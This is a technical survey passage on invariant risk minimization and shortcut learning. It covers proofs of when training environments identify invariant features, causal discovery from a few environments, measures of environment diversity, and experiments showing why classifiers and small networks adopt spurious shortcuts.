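In experiments, the repairs help with confidence more than with accuracy. Huh and Baidya used a Colored MNIST variant with 10% digit noise, where colour matched every label in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test environment, IRMv1 with an improved optimizer reached 91% accuracy with a loss of 0.47, and MRI-v1 reached 90% with a loss of 0.29. A network trained on images with uninformative colours had a loss of 0.24. With the usual penalty method, IRMv1 often collapsed to outputting zero. Neither IRMv1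 nor MRI-v1 clearly improved on ERM on the wildlife-camera photographs, and Huh and Baidya attribute this to a lack of support overlap between sites.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on the failure case from Kamath and colleagues:

| Method | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|
| ERM | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 76.8% |
| Risk variance alone | 82.9% |
| IRMv1 and risk variance, fixed weights | 81.6% |
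| IRMv1 and risk variance, adaptive weights | 83.7% |
| Training with uninformative colours | 86.5% |

The two-bit theory predicts 90% for all the first five, because its predictors differ only in confidence. Colour must therefore have changed some of the networks' classifications, which never happens in the exact solutions. The table is good evidence that comparing risks helps in practice, but weak evidence that the proof explains why. Combining the penalties also improves on risk variance alone by less than the variation between runs.

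Of nine methods compared on six datasets with more realistic shifts, the adaptive method had the best average rank and IRMv1 had the worst. But on the wildlife-camera data, ERM scored 30.8 on a measure that balances common and rare species, compared with 27.9 for the adaptive method and 15.1 for IRMv1.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, applies IRMv1's gradient penalty to training environments built so that the strength of the shortcuts varies between them. The method needs this variation, but building such environments requires already knowing which shortcuts to vary.

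Choosing among trained models without test data is even harder. When Chen and colleagues selected IRMv1 models on Colored MNIST by their accuracy in the training environments, accuracy in the reversed environment was 9.9%. Selecting by a combination of training loss and penalties raised it to 24.2%, less than half the accuracy of random guessing.

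## Proofs of when training environments suffice, and at what cost

In the last section's Gaussian model, the invariance test rejects every shortcut once there are more training environments than shortcut features. Other proofs require only two or three environments, however many features there are, but they rely on assumptions about how the environments differ, and training data can only partly confirm those assumptions.

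### Families of environments that vary smoothly

Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments by a parameter $\theta$, which could stand for the latitude of a camera site. Each value of $\theta$ fixes one joint distribution of inputs and labels. They ask whether the predictors that pass the invariance test for the values of $\theta$ seen in training also pass it for every other value.

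Proposition 7 shows that training environments may not suffice, even if the distribution changes continuously and the learner sees uncountably many environments. The counterexample uses the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. As $\theta$ rises from 0 to ¼, the digit bit disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while the colour bit's rate of disagreement rises from 0 to 30%. Beyond ¼, the colour bit's rate stays at 30% and the digit bit's rises from 10% towards 100%. A learner with unlimited data from every environment below ¼ would find the digit stable and the colour unstable. But a rule that follows the digit is wrong on almost every input when $\theta$ is close to 1.

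Proposition 8 replaces continuity with a stronger condition, that the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a power series, which is like a polynomial with infinitely many terms. Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are all analytic. An analytic function that is constant on even a short interval is constant everywhere. The digit's error rate in the counterexample isn't analytic, because it stays constant until $\theta=\tfrac14$ and then changes.

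Smoothing out the corner at ¼ would not help. Suppose the digit's error rate were 0.1 up to $\theta=1/4$ and $0.1+e^{-1/(\theta-1/4)}$ after it. This curve is infinitely differentiable, but the rate still approaches 36% as $\theta$ approaches 1.

If the probabilities are analytic in $\theta$ and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two training environments determine exactly which predictors are invariant over the whole family. "Almost any" means that two values of $\theta$ drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception.

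The proof uses the groups of inputs that a representation maps to the same value, such as all the red images. The invariance test compares each group's average label between environments. If a group's average label varies with $\theta$, two environments can give it the same average only if they satisfy an equation between analytic functions. Only a negligible set of pairs does, so almost every pair shows that the group is unstable. Finitely many inputs form only finitely many groups (15 in the two-bit case), so almost every pair reveals all the unstable groups at once.

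With infinitely many inputs, the last step fails, which is why the Gaussian model needs more environments than shortcut features. Any particular combination of shortcut features looks unstable in almost every pair of environments. But with at least two shortcut features, there are infinitely many combinations, and almost every pair has some combination that looks stable, like the sum $s$ in the last section. For infinite inputs, Kamath and colleagues prove their guarantee only when the training environments fill a region of the parameter space, such as an interval. They don't know whether a finite number could be enough.

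Rounding every feature to a finite grid would restore the two-environment guarantee for the Gaussian model, but would help little in practice. On a fine grid, the rounded version of a stable-looking combination would usually fail the test by so small a margin that only an enormous sample could reveal it.

The relaxed test also needs training environments that fill a region, even when the inputs are finite. Its guarantee is weaker, because the predictors that carry over to the whole family include the shortcut predictors that wrongly pass the test.

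No training data can establish that a family is analytic. The training environments in the counterexample also belong to an analytic family in which the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time for every $\theta$. A learner that sees only those environments cannot tell which family they come from.

### Causal structure from three environments

Two groups proved in 2026 that a few environments can reveal which features help produce the label. This result goes further than finding a predictor that stays accurate, and it requires stronger assumptions.

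Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, consider variables that influence one another without forming loops. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise. These functions, called mechanisms, are the same in every environment, and only the noise distributions change. Under further conditions, one base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to determine the whole causal graph, which records which variables directly cause which others. Earlier results for general mechanisms required more environments as the number of variables grew.

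The method first searches for a variable that causes none of the others. It uses the slope of the log-density, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the probability density changes with one variable. Subtracting an auxiliary environment's slope from the base environment's removes one term that depends on the unknown mechanisms. For a variable with no effects, this leaves a mechanism factor multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the variable's own noise. The method needs two auxiliary environments because dividing one's difference by the other's cancels the mechanism factor. The resulting ratio is independent of all the other variables. If the variable has effects, the ratio also depends on the noise of those effects. Once the method finds a variable with no effects, it removes that variable and repeats the procedure on the rest.

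Suppose $X_1=S_1$ and $X_2=aX_1+S_2$ with $a\neq0$, where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are Gaussian noise with mean zero. Both have variance 1 in the base environment. Their variances are ½ and ⅓ in the first auxiliary environment, and ⅓ and ½ in the second. The ratios are then

$$R_1=\frac{S_1-2aS_2}{2S_1-aS_2},\qquad R_2=2.$$

$R_2$ is constant and therefore independent of $X_1$, but $R_1$ varies with $X_2$, so $X_2$ must be the effect. No single environment could show this, because a linear Gaussian relation fits equally well in either direction.

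Every noise term has to shift, and the shifts must not be proportional. If the variances in the second auxiliary environment were ⅓ and ⅕, both ratios would equal ½ and would not distinguish one direction from the other. In this small example the learner would detect the problem, since at least one of two correlated variables must have an effect when there are no hidden common causes. Montagna and Locatello state more generally that the data are enough to determine whether some noise term failed to shift, but their appendix proves only that violations are rare, with measure zero among suitable analytic models.

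If the label is one of the variables, the graph separates the features that cause it from the shortcut features that it causes. This covers a shortcut whose noise level varies, as when $x_{\text{sh}}=y+\zeta$ and the variance of $\zeta$ differs between sites. It doesn't cover a shortcut equal to $\mu_e y$ plus noise, where $y$ is continuous and the coefficient $\mu_e$ changes, because that is a change of mechanism. It also doesn't cover a background that is correlated with the animal because of a third factor, such as where the photographers work, since the theorem assumes there are no hidden common causes. The variables in the graph must also be the ones observed, and Kamath and colleagues point out that causal assumptions of this kind are unlikely to hold for the pixels of an image.

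Montagna and Locatello tested a version of the method on simulated data with 3,000 observations per environment. They measured the share of true causal links that the estimated ordering would rule out, which is about 0.5 for a random ordering. The method's error was about 0.1 with 3 variables and 0.3 with 20, while four established methods for a single dataset did no better than a random ordering. Using five or seven environments instead of three made no clear difference, as the theorem predicts. But an error of 0.3 is still large for data built to suit the method, and they report no tests on real data.

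### Letting each feature compete for its role

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, treat a numerical label as a weighted sum of invariant features plus noise. In the basic version of their model, every other feature is a shortcut that depends on the label:

$$y=\sum_{j\in I}\beta_j x_j+\varepsilon,\qquad x_j=\mu_j^{(e)}+\alpha_j^{(e)}y+\xi_j\quad\text{for } j\notin I.$$

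The method assigns each feature one of two roles. Either the feature helps predict the label, with a weight $\beta_j$ that is the same in every environment, or the label predicts the feature, with a coefficient $\alpha_j^{(e)}$ that may differ between environments. The method then computes the probability of each assignment of roles, given the data.

Zhang and colleagues list shifts that together suffice to identify the invariant set $I$. If a candidate set leaves out some invariant features, the combined contribution of the omitted features to the label must change in mean or variance between at least two environments. If it adds shortcuts, the sum of $(\alpha_j^{(e)})^2/\sigma_j^2$ over them must change, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the noise $\xi_j$. If it does both, the regression on the candidate set must change. These conditions are stronger than necessary. For example, reversing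 the sign of every $\alpha_j$ reverses the direction of each shortcut but leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

Such a reversal helped in a simulation with ten features. Recovery of the invariant set was much better with three environments of 25 observations each, one of which had all the shortcut signs reversed, than with two identical environments of 50 observations each.

In identical environments, recovery succeeded with two or three invariant features once the sample was large enough, but with only one it stayed poor however large the sample was. The likely reason is that the simulated causes of the label are independent of one another, while its effects are correlated because they share a cause. So an assumption about how features relate to each other can replace variation between environments, but only if the assumption is true.

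If both kinds of feature carry enough signal and some further conditions hold, the probability the method assigns to the correct set of features approaches 1 as the data grow. Zhang and colleagues prove that, unless the shortcuts' effects cancel on average, a standard Bayesian regression on data pooled across environments comes to favour the set of all features over the correct set, by a factor that grows without limit as data are added.

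In simulations with 50 observations per environment and four irrelevant features, a refined version of the method found exactly the right set of features in 35% of runs with two environments, 90% with four and 95% with six. The best competing method did so in 3%, 17% and 40% of runs, and the pooled regression never did.

They also applied the method to measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells under 14 different perturbations. For the eight molecules where any method found an invariant set, an average of 54% of the features it selected were known causes, and it found 70% of the known causes. These results were better than most competing results but well below the near-perfect recovery in simulations.

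A learner can detect some violations of these assumptions from the training data. It can check whether each feature's mean, variance and correlation with the label hardly differ between environments. If no set of features predicts the label in the same way in every environment, the assumption of a shared mechanism has failed. But a feature whose relation to the label stayed the same could be either an invariant feature or a shortcut that the environments did not happen to vary.

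### Measuring how much environments differ

Zhou and colleagues work out how much variation is needed and how it trades off against sample size. In their model, the input has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ form the invariant subspace, the directions that carry the invariant features. The label $y$ is a fixed linear function of the invariant features plus noise. The other $d-k$ dimensions hold the shortcuts, which in the main version of the model equal $\mu_e y$ plus noise, where the vector $\mu_e$ depends on the environment.

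The separation parameter $\gamma$ measures how differently the environments treat the shortcuts. To compute it, fix the values of the invariant features, find the average value of each shortcut coordinate in every environment, and take the gap between the highest and lowest average. Then take the largest gap over the coordinates, and average its square over the values of the invariant features. The square root of the result is $\gamma$. When the label's predictable part has variance 1, as in the main version, this reduces to

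$$\gamma=\max_j\ \max_{e,e'}\ \big|\mu_{e,j}-\mu_{e',j}\big|.$$

If $\gamma=0$ in this model, the vectors $\mu_e$ are all the same and every environment has the same joint distribution of inputs and labels. Every $k$-dimensional subspace then passes the invariance test, including those made up of shortcuts, and unlimited data would not change that. The result applies to learners that identify the subspace by comparing environments. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues showed that a learner that assumes more about the features can sometimes do without differences between environments.

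A large $\gamma$ isn't enough either, because it depends only on the coordinate that varies most. Suppose there are two shortcut coordinates and three environments with $\mu_e$ equal to $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,-1)$. Each coordinate's coefficient varies by 2, so $\gamma=2$. But the two coefficients always add to 1, so the sum of the coordinates passes the invariance test, like the sum $s$ in the last section.

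Zhou and colleagues therefore also use the matrix

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue measures the variation in the shortcut direction that varies least. In the example, this eigenvalue is zero, and the direction that does not vary is the sum of the two coordinates. If the eigenvalue is positive, the environments expose every shortcut direction, except in exceptional cases where several changes cancel exactly.

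The main statistical theorem assumes that this eigenvalue is at least some constant times $\gamma^2$, together with several regularity conditions. The number of examples needed per environment is then about

$$n^*=C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2},$$

where $C_0$ depends on the noise and on how well the variation covers the different directions. The product $k(d-k)$ is the number of quantities that fix a $k$-dimensional subspace. With more than $2n^*$ examples per environment, some method has an average squared error of at most a constant times $k(d-k)/(nE\gamma^2)$. With fewer than $n^*/2$, every method has a large error on at least one problem of this kind.

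The factor $1/\gamma^2$ arises because the statistical difference between two nearby candidate subspaces grows with $\gamma^2$, and halving that difference doubles the number of examples needed to detect it. Halving $\gamma$ therefore quadruples the data required. A few environments that differ strongly can be more useful than many similar ones, if they still cover every shortcut direction.

### What the experiments on diversity support

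The simulations fit the theory well. The default setup has 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features found from 20% to 100%. Picking four features at random would also find 20% on average, so at $\gamma=0.1$ the method did no better than chance. By the formula, $\gamma=0.1$ requires 36 times as much data as $\gamma=0.6$. In separate comparisons, increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%, and a tenfold increase in the signal-to-noise ratio raised it from 75% to 93%.

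For image datasets, Zhou and colleagues report the accuracy on the worst group, such as the birds photographed against an unusual background:

| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy, low diversity | Worst-group accuracy, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ERM | 54% | 76% |
| Colored MNIST | IRM | 61% | 84% |
| Faces, hair colour | ERM | 76% | 89% |
| Faces, hair colour | IRM | 82% | 90% |
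| Birds, land or water | ERM | 68% | 84% |
| Birds, land or water | IRM | 74% | 86% |

These results are weaker evidence for the theory. On the face and bird datasets, "low diversity" means a strong correlation between the shortcut and the label, and "high diversity" means this correlation has been removed. Any method should do better when the shortcut predicts nothing. ERM, which doesn't compare environments, gained more than IRM on both datasets.

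On Colored MNIST, the diversity did come from different colour-flip rates, with $\gamma=0$ in one setting and 0.8 in the other. But ERM gained 22 points there as well, most likely because the average link between colour and label also weakened. IRM's lead over ERM grew only from 7 to 8 points. At $\gamma=0$ the invariance test has nothing to compare, so the 7-point lead must have another cause.

Another comparison on Colored MNIST, at $\gamma=0.4$, varied the amount of training data. With 500 images, IRM reached 72% accuracy on shifted data and a network trained on grey images reached 82%. With 2,000 images, they reached 91% and 93%. More data helped IRM, but the comparison can't separate the difficulty of finding the invariant features from the difficulty of learning digits in colour.

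Zhou and colleagues advise checking whether the environments are diverse enough before blaming an algorithm. They suggest training a network by ERM, measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, and taking the median over the features. Across the three datasets, the median was 0.12 to 0.22 in the low-diversity settings and 0.38 to 0.45 in the other settings.

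A low median is a useful warning, but a high one gives little reassurance because the median can be high even when one shortcut direction never varies, and in that case the invariance test accepts a shortcut. The check also applies only to features learned by ERM. When Zhou and colleagues computed the median on a network during IRM training, it fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while accuracy on shifted data rose from 89% to 95%, presumably because the network was discarding colour.

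### When the invariant features are identifiable but hard to find

Even if the data determine the invariant subspace, a learner still has to find it. Exhaustive search does this by scoring a finely spaced set of candidate subspaces. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it stays polynomial, growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The running time, however, grows with the number of candidates itself, which rises from 4,845 when choosing 4 features out of 20 to about $10^{42}$ when choosing 40 out of 200.

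Zhou and colleagues prove that, under an assumed hardness condition, no method can avoid this cost on every problem. The condition concerns data $(Z,Y)$ in which the label depends on $Z$ only through $v\cdot Z$, for a hidden vector $v$ with few nonzero entries. It supposes that some family of such problems has the following properties:

- A fast program can generate the data without knowing $v$.
- The vector $v$ has a clearly higher predictive score than any direction far from it, and a polynomial number of examples is enough to estimate the scores.
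- No polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, can find a vector close to $v$ with a constant probability of success.

To turn this into a problem about shortcuts, they run the generator separately in each environment and append one feature, $W=\mu_e Y$ plus noise. The invariant subspace is then the line through $v$. Exhaustive search finds this subspace from a polynomial number of examples by rewarding predictive power and penalizing label covariance that changes between environments. A polynomial-time method that found it would also find $v$, which contradicts the third property. The construction works with two environments, even if they differ strongly, so the difficulty doesn't come from low diversity.

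The condition is an assumption. Zhou and colleagues motivate it by the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a set of mutually connected points in a random network and an algorithm has to find them. Researchers widely assume this is infeasible when the hidden set is small enough, but Zhou and colleagues don't derive the condition from that assumption. They also warn that the most obvious version of the problem, in which the covariance between $Z$ and $Y$ points along $v$, is easy because a learner can estimate that covariance.

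The proof also shows only that finding the useful invariant features can be infeasible, not that detecting the shortcut can be. In the construction, $W$ is the only feature whose relation to the label changes, and a learner can spot it quickly by comparing its covariance with the label in two environments. Finding $v$ within $Z$ is still hard, but it would be just as hard with one environment and no shortcut.

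In their simulations, exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer examples. The simulated problems contain many features that look almost invariant, but the problems do not belong to the hard family. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which fast methods succeed, for example when the correlation with the label visibly changes for every shortcut but not for any invariant feature. They suggest that Colored MNIST and the face and bird datasets come close to this case.

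### Testing on requirements drawn afresh

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about environments the learner has not seen. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) instead calculate how much fresh testing would replace such assumptions. They study the gap between what a system's training rewards and what its designers want, and one example is a cow detector trained and tested only on grassy fields.

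They represent the designers' intention by a large population of proxies. A proxy is one specific requirement, made up of a loss function, a distribution of examples and the highest acceptable loss. An environment with a maximum acceptable risk is a proxy in this sense. For a trained system $h$, let $r_t(h)$ be its expected loss on proxy $t$ and $\tau_t$ the acceptable level, both between 0 and 1. The system's overall risk on a set of proxies is the average of

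$$\big(\max\{r_t(h)-\tau_t,\,0\}\big)^2.$$

The misalignment gap is this risk over the whole population minus the risk over the training proxies. If the gap and the training risk are both small, the system does well on the population too.

Theorem 1 shows how much sampling is enough to estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. One draws $8\log(4/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ fresh proxies from the population and the same number from the training set, then tests the system on $1/\epsilon$ new examples from each. The result holds for any system, however complex and however it was trained, because training ends before testing starts.

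With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this means about 3,500 fresh proxies and 70,000 examples. That precision is rather coarse, since a system that exceeded every acceptable level by 0.3 would have a risk of only 0.09. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the numbers rise to about 350,000 proxies and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe an estimator for which the number of examples grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon^3$.

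The theorem provides a way to test whether success on the training proxies extends to others, but doesn't prove that it does. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the conditions under which it does remain an open question. The fresh proxies must be independent draws from the population that matters, and few projects could collect data from thousands of independently chosen hospitals or camera sites. Because the risk is an average, a system could fail completely on 1% of the proxies and add at most 0.01 to it, so the guarantee doesn't rule out complete failure on some proxies.

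### Stability as evidence of truth

Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the paper that introduced IRM, argues in *Against All Likelihood* (November 2026) for invariance as a guide to truth. The proofs in this section support using invariance to reject relations more than to confirm them. If a feature's relation to the label changes between environments, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the learner has good reason not to trust that relation elsewhere. A stable relation gives the learner much weaker grounds for believing that it reflects how the label comes about.

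A relation can be stable without being part of the mechanism, as with the tides and the light at night. Zhang and colleagues give the example of downstream readouts in biology, which respond to the quantity of interest, possibly in the same way in every experiment. Someone who mistook such a readout for a cause would wrongly expect that changing the readout would change that quantity.

The other difficulty is that a relation's stability is evidence only to the extent that the environments could have disturbed it. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, adding any number of environments with the same $\mu_e$ leaves $\gamma$ at zero. A hundred more camera sites with the same link between animals and scenery would not help separate the two.

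## Experiments with planted shortcuts in classifiers and agents

The proofs in the earlier sections construct bad classifiers, but most don't show that training would find one. To study whether it does, researchers plant a shortcut of known strength in the training data, train a model, and test it where the shortcut no longer works.

### When ordinary training adopts a shortcut

Li's two-bit model from the first section is small enough to solve exactly. Let $Z$ be the invariant bit and $S$ the shortcut bit, each +1 or −1 like the label. $Z$ has correlation $\gamma$ with the label, and $S$ has correlation $\bar\rho$ with it on average over the training environments. The learner predicts the sign of $w_ZZ+w_SS$, and its penalty on large weights is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_Z^2+w_S^2)$.

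Suppose that the invariant bit is perfect ($\gamma=1$). Let $u=w_Z+w_S$, which is the score in favour of the correct label when the two bits agree, and $v=w_Z-w_S$, which is that score when they disagree. The training objective then splits into separate problems for $u$ and $v$:

$$\frac{1+\bar\rho}{2}\log(1+e^{-u})+\frac{1-\bar\rho}{2}\log(1+e^{-v})+\frac{\lambda}{4}(u^2+v^2)$$

If $\bar\rho$ is positive, the bits agree more often than not, so training makes $u$ larger than $v$ and the shortcut weight $w_S=(u-v)/2$ is positive. The classifier is still right on all four inputs because $u$ and $v$ are both positive. With $\bar\rho=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the weights are about 2.98 for the invariant bit and 0.85 for the shortcut.

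The proofs based on feature support construct classifiers of exactly this kind, and training always produces one in this model. With the weights above, a shortcut value beyond about 3.5 could override the invariant bit.

If the invariant bit is noisy, the inputs where the two bits disagree determine which one the classifier follows. With $\gamma=0.55$ and $\bar\rho=0.80$, the shortcut is right and the invariant bit wrong on 20.25% of training inputs, while the reverse holds on only 7.75%. Training therefore gives the shortcut the larger weight, and the classifier follows it on every input. Li proves that the classifier switches to the shortcut once $\bar\rho$ exceeds $\gamma$, whatever the size of the penalty. More data makes the choice of the shortcut more certain. With 600 examples, a learner that only compared the training errors of the two single-bit rules would pick the shortcut with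 a probability above 99%.

Ordinary training responds only to the average correlation. Two environments with shortcut correlations of 0.95 and 0.65 produce the same classifier as two environments with 0.80 each, even though the difference in the first pair is evidence that the shortcut is unstable.

Whether the switch does harm depends on where people use the classifier. In the two new environments from the first section, the shortcut rule's error is 15% in one and 65% in the other, compared with 22.5% for the invariant rule. Removing the shortcut would make the classifier worse in the first environment, and a developer can't learn from the training data which environment to expect.

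### Reliance on a shortcut despite a perfect invariant feature

In Li's model, a perfect invariant bit prevents errors on familiar values, but image classifiers often do worse. For example, networks misclassify cows on sand even though an animal's shape is enough to tell whether it is a cow. Earlier explanations assumed that the invariant feature was either noisy or harder to learn than the shortcut. To exclude both possibilities, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks where a flat boundary on the invariant features classifies everything correctly. The shortcut in these tasks takes only two values and is independent of the invariant features given the label.

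In the simplest such task, the invariant feature equals the label and the shortcut usually agrees with it. With unlimited training time, logistic regression on data like these approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. On this task, that classifier gives the shortcut no weight, so something else must cause the reliance on the shortcut seen in practice.

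Nagarajan and colleagues found that one reason classifiers use shortcuts is that some examples are harder than others. On MNIST digits, the max-margin classifier needs larger weights as the number of training images grows, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. Few examples contradict the shortcut, so modest weights on the invariant features are enough to classify them. The classifier can then use the shortcut to help with the hard cases in the majority, which keeps its total weights smaller. The researchers call this a geometric skew.

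Suppose that a shape measurement has magnitude 1 in the hardest majority photographs but 4 in all the minority ones, and that the background measurement is always 2 or −2. A classifier using only shape would need a weight of 1. The max-margin classifier gives shape a weight of 0.4 and the background a weight of 0.3. The hardest majority photographs score $0.4+0.6=1$, and the minority photographs score $1.6-0.6=1$. But a new photograph with a shape measurement of 1 and a misleading background scores $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, so the classifier gets it wrong. If the minority had included equally hard cases, the max-margin classifier would have ignored the background.

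In a task built from MNIST, the max-margin classifier became steadily less accurate under a reversed shortcut as the experimenters strengthened the planted correlation. They also added coloured lines to the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset and matched the colours to the labels only in training. A ResNet, a standard deep image network, was 84.6% accurate on the training distribution and 72.5% accurate on the test distribution.

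Limited training time can cause a classifier to rely on a shortcut even without a geometric skew. On the puzzle task, gradient descent first moves the shortcut weight in the direction of the average correlation, and the resulting reliance on the shortcut fades very slowly. If the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time and the loss is exponential, the shortcut's contribution to the score settles at about 1.1, while the invariant feature's contribution grows with the logarithm of the training time. The shortcut's contribution is a tenth of the invariant feature's after about $10^5$ units of time, but a hundredth only after about $10^{48}$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar rate for their class of tasks, with slower convergence for stronger correlations.

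To isolate this effect in real networks, they started with a balanced set of images and duplicated those in the majority group until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the shortcut, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These mechanisms explain why a classifier uses the shortcut, but a small shortcut weight may do no harm. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that relying on the shortcut can push accuracy below chance. Their inputs have 300 coordinates. One equals the label, another is a shortcut ten times as large that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the rest are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy in training, but less than 40% on test data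 where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

The model used the shortcut for most examples and memorized the rest by their noise. With many noise coordinates, memorizing a few examples takes only small weights and barely changes the other examples' scores. The memorized noise doesn't help on new data, and test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut more influence than the perfect feature if few enough examples contradict the shortcut, the noise has enough dimensions, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when there are more examples than weights.

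An observer could notice this failure using only data from the training environment. Based on the two accuracies, the model would score about 84% on new data from the training distribution, where the ideal classifier would score 100%. The gap would show that something was wrong, but not that the shortcut was the cause.

As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose losses that discourage very high scores as well as low ones, so that all training examples end up with similar scores in favour of their correct labels. In the linear task, exactly equal scores force the model to use only the perfect feature, provided there are more examples than coordinates. They tried four such losses on photographs and on online comments, where the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over two runs. They chose the training settings using validation data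 with shortcut labels for the first two columns of results, and using only the ordinary class labels for the last two.

| Dataset | ERM, shortcut labelled | Four new losses, shortcut labelled | ERM, shortcut unlabelled | Four new losses, shortcut unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, hair colour | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Birds, land or water | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
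| Comments, toxic or not | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat ERM in every comparison. But like the information bottleneck, they favor some classifiers over others and do not detect instability. If every training cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that used only the background could also give every example the same score.

### Learning the shortcut before the rule

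Those theorems are about linear models, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* covers a network with a hidden layer and a rule that no linear model can express. Each input is a string of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two values differ, and neither value alone predicts it. The shortcut is the third value, which matches the label in all but a minority fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

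Because the shortcut is informative by itself, the gradient moves every hidden unit towards it from the start. The gradient towards the true rule is much weaker at first, since a unit with random weights hardly responds to the right combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both responses grow exponentially, but the response to the shortcut starts roughly $\sqrt d$ times larger. Once the network follows the shortcut confidently, its loss is almost zero on the majority of examples, so the gradients that could have moved it towards the true rule shrink as well.

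The theorem applies to a training run with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the shortcut. As $d$ grows, accuracy at the end of this run approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log d$, and it does not cover longer training.

In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough fixed minority, however, the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Several hidden units learned the true rule after about 500 steps, while others continued to encode the shortcut.

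A simplified calculation for a single hidden unit indicates how the delay depends on the minority. Once the shortcut has settled, the response to the true rule grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is about 0.40 for a minority of 10%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. By this estimate, the rule takes more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut with a 1% minority as with a 10% minority. A network that relies on a shortcut early in training may therefore still learn the rule later, but a developer who stopped when the average accuracy looked good would probably stop too soon.

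### Features that are easier to extract

In Li's model, the two bits have the same size, so only their correlations with the label matter. If the shortcut were twice as large, it would need half the weight to have the same influence on the score, and would incur a quarter of the penalty. Under a heavy penalty, the correlation at which training switches to the shortcut would then fall from 0.55 to nearly 0.14. The large shortcut in Puli and colleagues' experiment has the same kind of advantage.

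This advantage is a form of what Hermann and colleagues call availability. To vary it, they embedded two hidden features in inputs with 100 coordinates and multiplied each feature by a scale factor. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. This bias increased with network depth.

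Their theory for very wide networks shows how the two influences combine. Let $a$ be a feature's scale and $\mu$ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. A network with ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$. If one feature is 90% predictive ($\mu = 1.28$) and the other is 85% predictive ($\mu = 1.04$), the less predictive feature needs only about 1.24 times the scale to be preferred. At 70% predictivity, it would need about 2.4 times the scale. Linear networks show no such bias. Because the calculation uses a simplified approximation of the network, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in a ninth derivative, it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

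In images, a feature's size can be the area it covers. When Hermann and colleagues gave a ResNet images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, it favoured the larger shape even if that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. They also trained networks on photographs of land birds and water birds in which the bird itself identified the class 99% of the time. As they strengthened the link between background and class, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour raised that accuracy.

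Someone who measured only the correlations in a dataset would miss this effect. Two collections of photographs could have the same proportion of cows on grass, yet the classifiers trained on them could differ because the cows fill more of the frame in one collection.

### A stronger shortcut that helped

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found that a weaker correlation between the shortcut and the label is not always safer. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The correct label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. The shortcut ratio is the share of training lists on which the shortcut gives the correct label.

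Each setting had 30 runs with different random seeds. A run succeeded if, at any of the regular checks, it correctly classified all 2,048 lists in a test set where the shortcut always gives the wrong answer. The table shows how many runs succeeded. An attention head is a transformer component that selects which parts of the input to combine.

| Transformer | Ratio 0.50 | Ratio 0.70 | Ratio 0.90 |
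|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| One layer, two attention heads | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
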